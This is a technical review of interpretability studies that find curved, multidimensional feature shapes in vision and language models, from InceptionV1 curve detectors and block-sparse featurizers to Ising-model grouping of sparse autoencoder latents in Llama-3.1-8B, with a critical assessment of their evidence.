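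In a later study, *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) worked without latents by choosing a task whose prompt states the target. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words, and traced the target length to layer 18 by swapping activations between prompts. Three attention heads in that layer respond most strongly at different stages of the sentence, and their combined output grows as the end approaches. When the model was given random strings of equal length, the heads' vectors for position and target length lay on aligned curves, with the same ringing as in Claude. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Claude study, so they already knew what such a mechanism might look like.

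Dunefsky and colleagues then worked in the opposite order from the Claude study. They used the heads' outputs to build detectors for the last words before a target, and ran them on unlabelled text from The Pile and a collection of chats. They found some of the strongest responses at the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cryptographic hashes, cells in text tables and DNA sequences. None of these was on their list of tasks, and the DNA sequences gave them the idea for the experiment with equal-length strings.

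## Curve detectors in the vision model InceptionV1

In Claude, ten latents each responded to their own range of character counts, and together they followed one curve. Researchers had found a similar pattern years earlier in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, where a family of neurons responds to curved edges at different angles. Three studies have described this family, first as separate neurons, then as latents of a sparse autoencoder, and finally as one continuous shape. Researchers can draw a curve at a chosen angle, so they could check the results of all three studies against a known variable.

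### Ten neurons with gaps between them

InceptionV1 lays a grid over an image and computes the same set of neurons at every position. The values of a layer's neurons at one position form an activation, with one coordinate per neuron. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve neurons in layer 3b. The images that excited each neuron most suggested that the neurons differed mainly in the orientation they responded to.

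The researchers drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Each neuron responded most at one orientation, and its response fell off on either side in a rough bell shape. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on natural images. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference.

Natural images have no angle labels, so Cammarata sorted over 800 of them by hand for one neuron, without seeing how the neuron had responded. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. The true share may be higher, because some images he had marked as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves.

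The ten neurons left two large gaps and several smaller ones in the range of orientations. *Double curve detectors*, which respond to curves at two orientations, partly filled these gaps. Curve neurons in two earlier layers had *echoes*, weaker responses to curves rotated by 180°, but the ten in 3b had none.

### Latents in the gaps

Cammarata and colleagues measured one neuron at a time, so they could miss any feature that the network spreads over many neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) searched for such features by training sparse autoencoders on five early layers, then tested the latents from layer 3b with the same kind of artificial curves. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those the known neurons detect.

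One double curve neuron split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two orientations and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the latent for both orientations weakened and the other two strengthened. This fits the idea that the neuron represents two separate features. But the penalty favours some descriptions over others, so the experiment can't show whether the network also has a double-curve feature.

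Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples instead of a systematic count. The autoencoder for 3b was trained on only one part of the layer. Later experiments showed that many features extend across several parts, so it may have missed some.

Training needed no labels, but Gorton knew to look for curve detectors and knew how the missing ones should behave. The gaps were visible only because Cammarata and colleagues had measured the neurons against known angles.

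### Blocks in place of single directions

Filling the gaps raises the question of how many curve detectors the network has. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the many separate latents are an artefact of the autoencoder, and that the network represents all orientations in one continuous shape. Cammarata co-authored the paper.

Their method starts from a model proposed by Bhalla and colleagues, in which each activation is the sum of a few points, each on a different low-dimensional shape. Fel and colleagues add the assumption that every shape lies within a flat subspace of b dimensions:

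$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

D_g contains b directions that span one subspace, called a *block*. The b numbers in z_g locate a point inside that block. S is the small set of blocks active in activation x. A *block-sparse featurizer* learns the blocks by reconstructing each activation from a few of them.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder limits how many single directions can be active. The featurizer instead limits how many blocks can be active, and the coordinates inside an active block can take any value. It ranks blocks by their *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. On a circle of radius 1, the points (0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0) both have norm 1, so one two-dimensional block can be equally active at every point on the circle. Fel and colleagues leave out the ReLU because it would set negative coordinates to zero and preserve only a quarter of the circle. The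 norm also stays the same when the axes inside a block rotate, which suits a circle because it has no natural axes.

They built three versions:

| Version | How it computes the coordinates | Which blocks stay active |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | an encoder learned separately from the decoder | the k blocks with the largest norms |
| Grassmannian | the decoder's own directions, at right angles within each block, times one learned scale | the k blocks with the largest norms |
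| Group lasso | an encoder learned separately from the decoder | every block whose norm exceeds a learned threshold; training penalises the sum of the norms |

Fel and colleagues also derive block sparsity from a statistical model. Each block is either off or contributes a point drawn uniformly from a ball, and the activation includes random noise. The most probable set of coordinates minimises the reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. Because the distribution is uniform, the model doesn't make a ring more likely than a disc or a tangle. The method therefore assumes less about shape than fitting a circle does. It assumes that activations are sums of parts, that each part fits in a small flat subspace, and that few parts are present at once.

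### Artificial data made to the same recipe

To test whether training can find the right blocks, Fel and colleagues made artificial activations from 128 known shapes in 128 dimensions. Half were straight segments, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each activation was the sum of random points on four of the shapes, with no noise added.

For each shape, they picked the block whose activity best predicted whether the shape was present, and measured how well that block alone reproduced the shape's contribution. The three block-sparse featurizers had an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97 per block, compared with about 0.53 for a standard sparse autoencoder. Using the true subspaces gave the ceiling of 0.99.

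That last comparison puts the standard autoencoder at a disadvantage by limiting it to as many latents as the shape's subspace has dimensions. The limit for a circle is two, but a standard autoencoder normally covers a circle with many latents. Grouping those latents after training may still recover the whole circle.

The artificial data also follow the equation behind the method, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. The competing method in *From Directions to Regions* assigns each activation to one local region, and it scored only 0.38 on activations that combine four shapes. When Fel and colleagues changed it to add several regions together, it reached 0.88. Data with one region per activation might well have reversed the ranking.

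The researchers also reported each method at its best setting. For the vanilla version, that setting allowed four active blocks, exactly the number of shapes in each activation, which nobody knows in a real network.

### One ring and its harmonics

Fel and colleagues then trained a Grassmannian featurizer on InceptionV1. One block was active for curves at every orientation, and its points formed a single closed loop. They had given the block 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs, to see whether the loop extended into the extra ones.

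They drew curves at 1,800 angles and split the block's contribution into *harmonics*. For a curve at angle θ, harmonic ω has the position

$$(\cos \omega\theta,\ \sin \omega\theta)$$

in a plane of its own, apart from its size and starting angle. Take a curve at 30° and the same curve turned by 180°, to 210°. In the first harmonic, the two are at opposite points, (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.87, −0.50). The second harmonic doubles the angles to 60° and 420°. Since 420° is a full turn plus 60°, both curves are at (0.50, 0.87). The second harmonic therefore identifies a curve's orientation only up to a half turn, and the third only up to a third of a turn.

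A neuron that depends strongly on the second harmonic will respond again after 180°. Suppose its response is

$$r(\theta) = \cos(\theta - 30^\circ) + 2\cos 2(\theta - 30^\circ)$$

with negative values set to zero. It responds with 3 at 30°, 0 at 120° and 1 at 210°, so it has an echo a third as strong as its main response. If it instead combined the first three harmonics equally, it would give 3 at 30° and −1 at 210°, and the echo would disappear. So the second harmonic can be present in neurons with or without echoes.

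According to Fel and colleagues, this explains why certain families of curve neurons repeat every 180°. They cite *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) for that observation, but that article describes the curve detectors as ten copies rotated around the full circle. It says only that some rotating features repeat at 180° because of symmetry, as a straight line does. The echoes in *Curve Detectors* fit the explanation better, but they occur in the two layers before 3b, so a test would need to compare the harmonics layer by layer.

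The table gives each harmonic's share of the variation, in per cent. The last row is theoretical and shows what the shares would be if every neuron had the same bell-shaped response, centred on a different angle.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's raw response to the curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| The block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
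| A circle plus random noise, passed through the block | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bell-shaped responses with a standard deviation of 20° (calculated) | 43.4 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 7.0 |

The third row is the researchers' control, which rules out noise and the featurizer as sources of the harmonics. But noise that changes independently at each of 1,800 angles spreads over about 900 harmonics, so almost any smooth departure from a circle would stand out from it.

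The bell-shaped responses are a more demanding comparison. For a bell with standard deviation σ, in radians, the share of harmonic ω is proportional to exp(−ω²σ²), whatever the neurons' preferred angles. The table's width of 20° was chosen to match the raw response, and real responses aren't perfect bells. Still, the shares calculated from this one adjustable number are close to all four measured shares. The higher harmonics are real, but they may be another way to describe the narrow responses that Cammarata and colleagues had already plotted. Since those responses were wider for more tightly curved lines, the shares presumably also depend on the radius of the test curves.

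In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun write that block sparsity revealed the harmonics "without targeting it directly". This is a fair description of the training, which used no angles and no preference for harmonics. But they chose curves because earlier work had established what to expect, and they needed the angle of every test image to compute the harmonics. PCA can separate harmonics without labels if all orientations are equally common. Someone looking at the second harmonic's plane would then see a ring, but would need the angles to know that the points go round it twice.

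It is also unclear what Fel and colleagues mean when they say the neurons read from this shape. A neuron in the same layer is one of the coordinates the featurizer used to build the block, so its response is a one-dimensional view of the loop. Showing that later layers use the loop would require an intervention, and the study includes none for InceptionV1. The separate detectors and the loop can both be valid descriptions, just as Gurnee and colleagues accepted both the latents and the curve as correct descriptions of the character counts in Claude.

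### How many dimensions a visual concept takes

Fel and colleagues then studied a network whose shapes nobody knows, Meta's vision model DINOv3, which learns from unlabelled images. Larger blocks always rebuild activations better, so rebuilding error can't determine the right block size. The researchers instead used *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This includes the bits for naming the active blocks, giving their coordinates and correcting the remaining error, plus a share of the bits for describing the block directions.

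Grouping directions into blocks can save many bits when specifying which ones are active. Specifying 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. If each block has four dimensions, an ordinary autoencoder with the same total number of directions has 32,768 latents, and specifying 64 of them takes about 664 bits.

The researchers allowed an error of 20% of the variance because that much error barely affected image classification and segmentation, although depth estimation needed about twice that precision. The Grassmannian featurizer needed fewer bits with multidimensional blocks than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and it usually needed the fewest with blocks of two to four dimensions.

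Each curve in their plots varies the block size but keeps the number of blocks fixed, so the version with single directions has only a quarter as many directions as the version with four-dimensional blocks. This weakens the comparison. For the vanilla featurizer, the best block size ranged from one to three dimensions, so in some settings single directions did at least as well as larger blocks. Fel and colleagues say that the minima are shallow and that only the direction of the effect is reliable.

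They then measured how many dimensions each block uses. Their main measure, the *stable rank*, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the block size if the variation is spread evenly. Its average levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. They concluded from this that most visual concepts in DINOv3 take two to four dimensions.

The *effective rank* also counts weaker directions and gives a different number, about 10 for the Grassmannian and vanilla blocks with 16 dimensions. An average also can't show what most concepts are like. And several one-dimensional concepts could share a block, since the limit on active blocks doesn't restrict how many dimensions each active block uses. Ruling this out would require something like the reducibility scores that Engels and colleagues applied to weekdays, and Fel and colleagues don't report such scores.

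The curve block is larger than usual. Its first three harmonics take up six dimensions, so they would not all fit in the three-dimensional blocks that the researchers used for most of their work on DINOv3.

### Light and shadow

Fel and colleagues tested two of the new shapes in DINOv3 against a known variable, lighting. They rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun, and ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all the objects. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked how much shadow the object cast. Both were active for all twelve objects, including a teapot, a cow and a rabbit, so they don't depend on one kind of object.

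A label-free method produced the blocks, but the researchers found these two by ranking the blocks with labels, as they might have for an ordinary latent. They also had reason to try lighting because some of them had reported traces of it in an earlier study. The ranking and the check seem to use the same renders, so new objects would make a better test. Still, a chance match across twelve objects and many sun positions is unlikely.

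The evidence for a multidimensional shape is weaker than the evidence that the network represents light. The block's norm followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, but a norm is a single number, which one latent could also encode. The researchers also coloured image patches by their position inside the block, and the colours ordered the patches from dark to bright. They say an ordinary autoencoder would split lighting into many latents, but they show no results from one on these renders.

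Other blocks came closer to discovery, because nobody had to propose their variables in advance. One block ran from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, and others followed the parts of an arch or of a hand holding an object. But a person still had to recognise these variables by looking at patches coloured by position, and there is no ground truth to check them against.

The researchers intervened on one such block in SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They asked for a pretzel and fixed the pretzel block at different points taken from real activations, and the model drew pretzels with different twists and knots. This shows that the block affects what the model draws. But when they laid a grid over blocks for other concepts, the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

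### The shapes a featurizer can return

Fel and colleagues call a featurizer a hypothesis about how activations arise. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues had worked out what several standard autoencoders assume. A latent's *receptive field* is the set of activations for which it is active. The latent can represent one concept cleanly only if its receptive field can match the region where that concept occurs.

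In a ReLU autoencoder, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is above a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose one concept produces short activations around the origin and another produces long ones in all directions. No flat boundary can separate them, so no latent can respond only to the short ones.

A *TopK* autoencoder keeps a fixed number of latents active, so whether a latent is active depends on how it compares with the others. This divides the space by angle, which allows some boundaries that a ReLU autoencoder can't produce. But the fixed number is a problem if concepts have different numbers of dimensions, because a one-dimensional concept gets as many active latents as a four-dimensional one. A ReLU autoencoder can vary the number. In experiments with artificial and real activations, Hindupur and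 colleagues found that autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit the autoencoders' assumptions.

The same reasoning applies to blocks. The vanilla and Grassmannian versions activate the same number of blocks for a patch of empty sky as for a crowded street, and all their blocks have the same maximum size. A weak concept in a busy patch may drop out because other blocks have larger norms. Two concepts in the same subspace that differ only in strength are hard to tell apart. The group lasso version can vary the number of active blocks, but it still divides activations into flat subspaces of one size.

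Methods that replace one assumption tend to introduce another. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. Fel and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SpaDE, object that it treats an activation as belonging to one region instead of as a sum of several shapes. Bhalla and colleagues note that featurizers that combine a few landmark points can only reconstruct points between those landmarks.

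Unlike a fit to a chosen shape, a block-sparse featurizer can find a loop that nobody specified. But it would have difficulty with a hierarchy, in which one concept exists only inside another, or with a shape that unfolds over many tokens. Fel and colleagues expect such structures to need other designs, and suspect that block sparsity wouldn't suit language if applied directly.

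## Searching one layer of Llama-3.1-8B for unnamed shapes

Bhalla and colleagues searched layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for shapes without naming a variable first. They used ordinary sparse autoencoders, whose latents are single directions, instead of the blocks that Fel and colleagues used for InceptionV1. They then looked for a better way to group the latents. They recovered shapes they already knew about, for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one that nobody had proposed, for the uncertainty of measurements in scientific text.

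### Three ways to cover a curve

The latents of an autoencoder can represent a curve in three ways. The most economical is *capture*, in which a small set of latents S spans the flat subspace that contains the curve. These latents alone rebuild every point on it:

$$\left\| x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, D_i \right\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the curve}$$

Here z_i(x) is the activity of latent i, D_i is its decoder direction, and ε is the allowed error. S can have at most as many latents as the subspace has dimensions, so the latents work like coordinate axes.

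In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve with little overlap, so moving along the curve switches one latent off and the next one on. A longer curve therefore needs more latents, even if it fits in the same subspace.

In *dilution*, several latents are active at every point on the curve, and the active set changes gradually along it. Covering the curve therefore takes many more latents than its subspace has dimensions, often about ten times as many.

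Capture is harder than the definition suggests, because latents can't be negative. Two perpendicular latents reach only a quarter of a circle. Reaching every point takes at least three, at 120° to one another, with a different pair active on each third of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture occurs, but it assumes an idealised procedure that allows negative activity. It also requires every pair of decoder directions to have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of dimensions, so the limit for a circle is 1/3. Engels and colleagues found thousands of latents in Mistral 7B with neighbours at a cosine similarity above 0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover autoencoders like theirs.

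To find out what real autoencoders do, Bhalla and colleagues used labels. They collected activations for nine variables, including age, temperature, day, year, colour and sentence length. For each variable, they chose latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained most of the remaining variation, and measured how well the chosen latents rebuilt the activations. With capture, the score for a circle should level off after two or three latents. Instead, the average score kept rising well beyond the number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. (An average over nine variables and five types of autoencoder could hide a few shapes that a small set did capture.)

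*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of the study, gives temperature as an example. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" responds at one end of the curve, and one for extreme heat responds at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader wouldn't expect a temperature scale from either one.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, but the latents for one shape need not have similar directions. In capture, their directions may be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of zero.

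When latents cover separate stretches of a circle, the cosine similarity between neighbours depends on the number of latents. If n latents are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, neighbours are 360°/n apart. With seven latents, the similarity is 0.62, above the cut-off of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. With five, it is 0.31, so the same cut-off would break up the group. A component shared by all the latents raises every similarity, and the weekday latents probably have one, since their points form a cone.

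Grouping latents by direction therefore works best when many latents cover a shape around a common direction, as they do for days and months. This bias may partly explain why Engels and colleagues recognised so few shapes. It can't be the whole explanation, because they also tried grouping latents by joint activity and found nothing interesting.

### Fields and couplings

Counting how often latents are active together also has problems. A latent that is active on almost every token will co-occur with all the others, and two latents may co-occur only because both respond to the topic of the text.

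Bhalla and colleagues deal with both problems by fitting an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons. It uses only whether each latent is active, with s_i = +1 for active and s_i = −1 for inactive. The logarithm of the probability of a complete pattern of active and inactive latents is

$$\ln p(s) = c + \sum_i h_i\, s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i\, s_j$$

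The constant c makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1. The *field* h_i reflects how readily latent i is active regardless of the others. The *coupling* J_ij describes the direct connection between two latents when the states of all the others stay fixed. It follows from the numbers of tokens on which both, neither or only one of the two is active:

$$J_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{i\text{ only}}\; n_{j\text{ only}}}$$

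A positive coupling means that when one latent is active, the other is more likely to be active, and a negative coupling means that it is less likely. If the coupling is zero, knowing the state of one gives no further information about the other.

Suppose an autoencoder has four latents, for weather reports, cold, heat and a common grammatical pattern. The grammar latent is active on 90% of tokens, whatever the others do. These are invented token counts for the other three:

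| | Cold and heat | Cold only | Heat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather latent active | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Weather latent inactive | 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000,000 |

Without the weather latent, we would add the two rows. Cold and heat would then coincide on 1,001 tokens, compared with about 350 if they were independent, so they would appear to attract each other. But they coincide mainly because both are common in weather reports. Within the first row, their coupling is

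$$\tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{9{,}000 \times 9{,}000} = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1}{81} \approx -1.10$$

The second row gives the same value. Once we know whether the text is about the weather, cold and heat exclude each other, as opposite ends of a scale should.

The same calculation gives a coupling of 1.73 between weather and cold, and also between weather and heat. The grammar latent has a coupling of zero with all three, because its field accounts for its high rate of activity. A simple count would have linked it to them, since it is active on 90% of the tokens where cold is active.

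Bhalla and colleagues group latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the signs. In the example, weather, cold and heat form a group without grammar. The signs then indicate how the latents represent the shape. Capture should give mostly positive couplings, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture.

Adding up the probabilities of every pattern of thousands of latents is infeasible, so the method fits the fields and couplings that best predict each latent's state from all the others. A penalty suppresses couplings that have little support in the data. The *Louvain community detection* algorithm then sorts the latents into strongly coupled groups. Finally, the method checks that a few PCA directions account for most of each group's activity.

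Negative couplings are hard to measure for rare concepts. Suppose the latents for Monday and Friday are each active on one token in 100,000. If they were independent, they would both be active on about one token in 10 billion, so never seeing them together in 500 million tokens is no evidence that they exclude each other. A rare shape whose latents don't overlap could therefore be almost undetectable from the couplings. When neighbouring latents do overlap, their positive couplings can link them into a group, so dilution may help the search find rare shapes even though it makes the groups less distinct.

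### Forty-eight shapes with known answers

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations, where they knew the correct groups. They used eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, giving 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of random points on four of the shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They scaled all the shapes to the same typical size so that the largest ones wouldn't dominate the training.

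They then trained nine autoencoders with 512 latents each, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once. They measured capture by how well each shape could be rebuilt from about as many latents as its subspace has dimensions. This score was highest with about four active latents and lower with fewer or more. But the couplings matched the true shapes most clearly with about 8 to 16 active latents.

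The optimum of four active latents is odd, because the shapes take 2.6 dimensions each on average, so spanning the subspaces of four shapes requires at least ten or eleven active latents. With only four, each shape gets one on average, which is closer to shattering than to capture. The optimum matches the number of shapes in each activation, as it did for one of Fel and colleagues' featurizers.

Activations rebuilt from the recovered groups reproduced all eight types of shape, even outside the best range for capture. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than a search of real text. Each shape appeared in one in twelve activations, independently of the others. In language, some concepts are thousands of times rarer than others, and related ones often appear together.

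### Nine latents and five measures

For Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared the couplings with four simpler measures of similarity. They took the top three latents for each of three variables (colours, days and temperature) and checked whether each measure gave high values within a variable and low values between variables:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | decoder directions | no clear groups |
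| Pearson correlation | strength of activity | no clear groups |
| Pointwise mutual information | how often two latents coincide, relative to chance | not among the two clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one latent is active when the other is | clear groups |
| Ising coupling | direct connection, with all other latents fixed | clear groups |

The test is very small, with nine latents making 36 pairs, only nine of which belong to the same variable. The researchers had also used labels to choose the variables and the latents. Colours, days and temperature are easy to tell apart, so the result doesn't show whether a measure could separate days from months among thousands of other latents.

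The test also puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage compared with a full search. If the three latents for days respond to Monday, Wednesday and Friday, they may point in quite different directions. Engels and colleagues connected such latents through those for the days in between, which this test leaves out. The poor result here is therefore compatible with their success in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

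The comparison also doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation, since conditional co-activation gave clear groups too. The Ising model should do better when topics or very frequent latents distort the simpler measure, as in the weather example, but a comparison on nine latents from three unrelated variables barely tests this.

### A shape for measurement uncertainty

For the search, Bhalla and colleagues used an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, which gives about 537 million possible pairs of latents. An average of 64 latents were active per token. The autoencoder reconstructed 86% of the variation in the activations, so the search could not find shapes that lie mainly in the other 14%.

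Temperature, colours and political bias appeared as separate groups with recognisable shapes. This supports the method, because it formed the groups without using the labels. But these are only three of the nine variables the researchers had studied with labels. They don't report whether the search also recovered the other six, including the days of the week, so the share of known shapes it misses is unclear.

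The new shape follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. It illustrates what a label-free search can add, since a researcher listing variables to test would probably think of dates and colours long before measurement error.

The evidence for it is thin, however. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how many groups they examined, how they chose this one, or how many had no recognisable meaning, so we can't tell whether the search usually produces interpretable shapes or this was the best of several hundred. Passing the PCA check is also weak evidence, because activity that comes mostly from a few latents varies in only a few directions anyway. Levinson's control, which put random groups of latents through the same screening, would help.

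The researchers tested some of the known shapes with interventions. They moved activations in small steps between the centroids for successive values and measured the probabilities of suitable words, such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" for temperature. The model's outputs changed smoothly. They list interventions for temperature, age, years, colours and days, but not for measurement uncertainty.

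A researcher could next try a labelled fit. She could write the same sentence with different error margins, such as "12.0 ± 0.1 cm" and "12.0 ± 3 cm", and check whether the activations move along the shape in order of margin size. She would also need sentences that vary in length or technical style but not in uncertainty, since the group might track length or style instead. She could then steer along the shape to test whether the model's wording becomes more or less cautious.

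Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about grouping latents after training. They call it "a workaround, not a solution", partly because, from their analysis, they expect clear groups for capture and shattering but not for dilution, and dilution is what they found in real autoencoders. Goodfire also doubts that this is the most efficient approach and says it is developing new architectures for finding shapes.

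### Other searches without labels

Density clustering also groups latents by decoder direction, but it includes only those in crowded regions and treats the rest as noise. It left at least 65% of the latents ungrouped in every layer of GPT-2 small, and more than 90% in Gemma-2-2B. One group contained latents for the days of the week and for "yesterday", and a PCA plot of their directions resembled the weekday circle. Other groups contained the points of the compass or different senses of the word "side". These groups are easy to interpret, but the only shape among them, the weekday circle, was already known.

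Recursive k-means clusters the activations directly, without an autoencoder. On layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, it first divides the activations into 64 clusters, then repeatedly splits each cluster in two, up to a total of 2,048. Many clusters correspond to grammar or subject matter. For example, the preposition "in" has separate clusters for its use after a verb, at the start of a sentence and in medical text. But the method puts each activation in exactly one cluster, even though an activation may contain a day, a topic and a grammatical role at once. It also describes each cluster by its centroid, so someone would still have to check whether some of these points form a curve.

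The mixture of factor analyzers in *From Directions to Regions* gives each region more structure. Region k has a centre μ_k and a matrix W_k whose columns are the main directions of variation around that centre. An activation in the region is then approximately

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where z gives its position within the region. A curved shape can pass through several such regions, each of which is locally flat. The difficulty is again that activations combine several concepts. If two independent curves need ten regions each, covering every combination of them could take 100. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture of this kind on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, it explained about 55% of the variation, compared with at least 84% for their main autoencoders.

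*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses latents that multiply two weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, whereas an ordinary latent starts from just one. Adding such products can give x² + y², which is constant around a circle. This makes it possible to detect a whole circle at once, without first covering it in pieces.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for larger patterns among the decoder directions of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b. They grouped latents that were often active within the same 256 tokens, without using the directions, then checked where each group's directions lay. Latents for code and mathematics occupied one region, and latents for ordinary English occupied another. The groups matched the directions far more closely than expected by chance.

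This need not contradict the claim by Bhalla and colleagues that decoder directions are a poor guide to which latents belong together, because Li and colleagues divided about 16,000 latents into two or three large groups. Directions can reflect whether a latent belongs to code or prose without showing which six latents cover a temperature scale.

Li and colleagues also searched for parallelograms and trapezoids, such as the one formed by Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern if the step from country to capital is always the same. Their first search, which looked among the latents without using labels, found mostly noise. To find out why, they needed pairs of words whose relations they already knew. In the model's activations for those pairs, one of the main directions reflected word length, which was hiding the shapes. The shapes became much clearer after they used *linear discriminant analysis*,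 which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. Part of this improvement follows from choosing directions that way.

### Do the same groups come back?

A new group would be more convincing if it reappeared in a retrained autoencoder, though individual latents often don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

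In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual latents by training 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing if another run contained one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. This average isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the models, autoencoder sizes and matching rules differ.

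The unstable latents were active less often and mostly responded to details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the rebuilt activations. Instability may therefore harm a search for concepts less than one would expect from the overall percentages, although a rare concept could still depend on unstable latents.

More training data helps too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B and the type of autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used in their search, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on these smaller samples rebuilt activations almost as accurately as the full one, so two autoencoders can perform similarly at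 rebuilding activations while dividing them into different latents.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved shapes explain some of this instability, because many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. Suppose two autoencoders each cover a circle with three evenly spaced latents, but one set is rotated by half a step. Every latent is then 60° from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. With seven latents, half a step is only 26° and the similarity is 0.90, so all of them match. Curvature could therefore explain instability in sparsely covered shapes, but it is a weaker explanation for a circle with many latents.

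If the latents for a shape change while the shape stays the same, the subspace they span should reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace of the unstable latents as a whole did reappear. But those latents spread over roughly 60% of the activation's dimensions, and any two subspaces of that size overlap heavily, so the result is little evidence about whether the two or three dimensions of a particular shape reappear.

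Bhalla and colleagues made a more specific comparison between different types of autoencoder. The decoder directions matched poorly, and the latents' activity on random text matched only slightly better. When they used only activations from one of the labelled shapes, the latents' activity matched closely. They conclude that autoencoders preserve the shape even when their latents differ. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, this is partly guaranteed, because an autoencoder that rebuilds activations accurately must preserve how they are arranged.

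The comparison also relied on labels to select the activations, so it doesn't test whether a search would find the same groups again. Testing that would require training the autoencoder several times from different starting weights, repeating the grouping each time, and counting how often a group for measurement uncertainty appears. None of these studies did this. The closest evidence is that crosscoders of different sizes agreed on the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Gurnee and colleagues had used the known counts to identify those latents.
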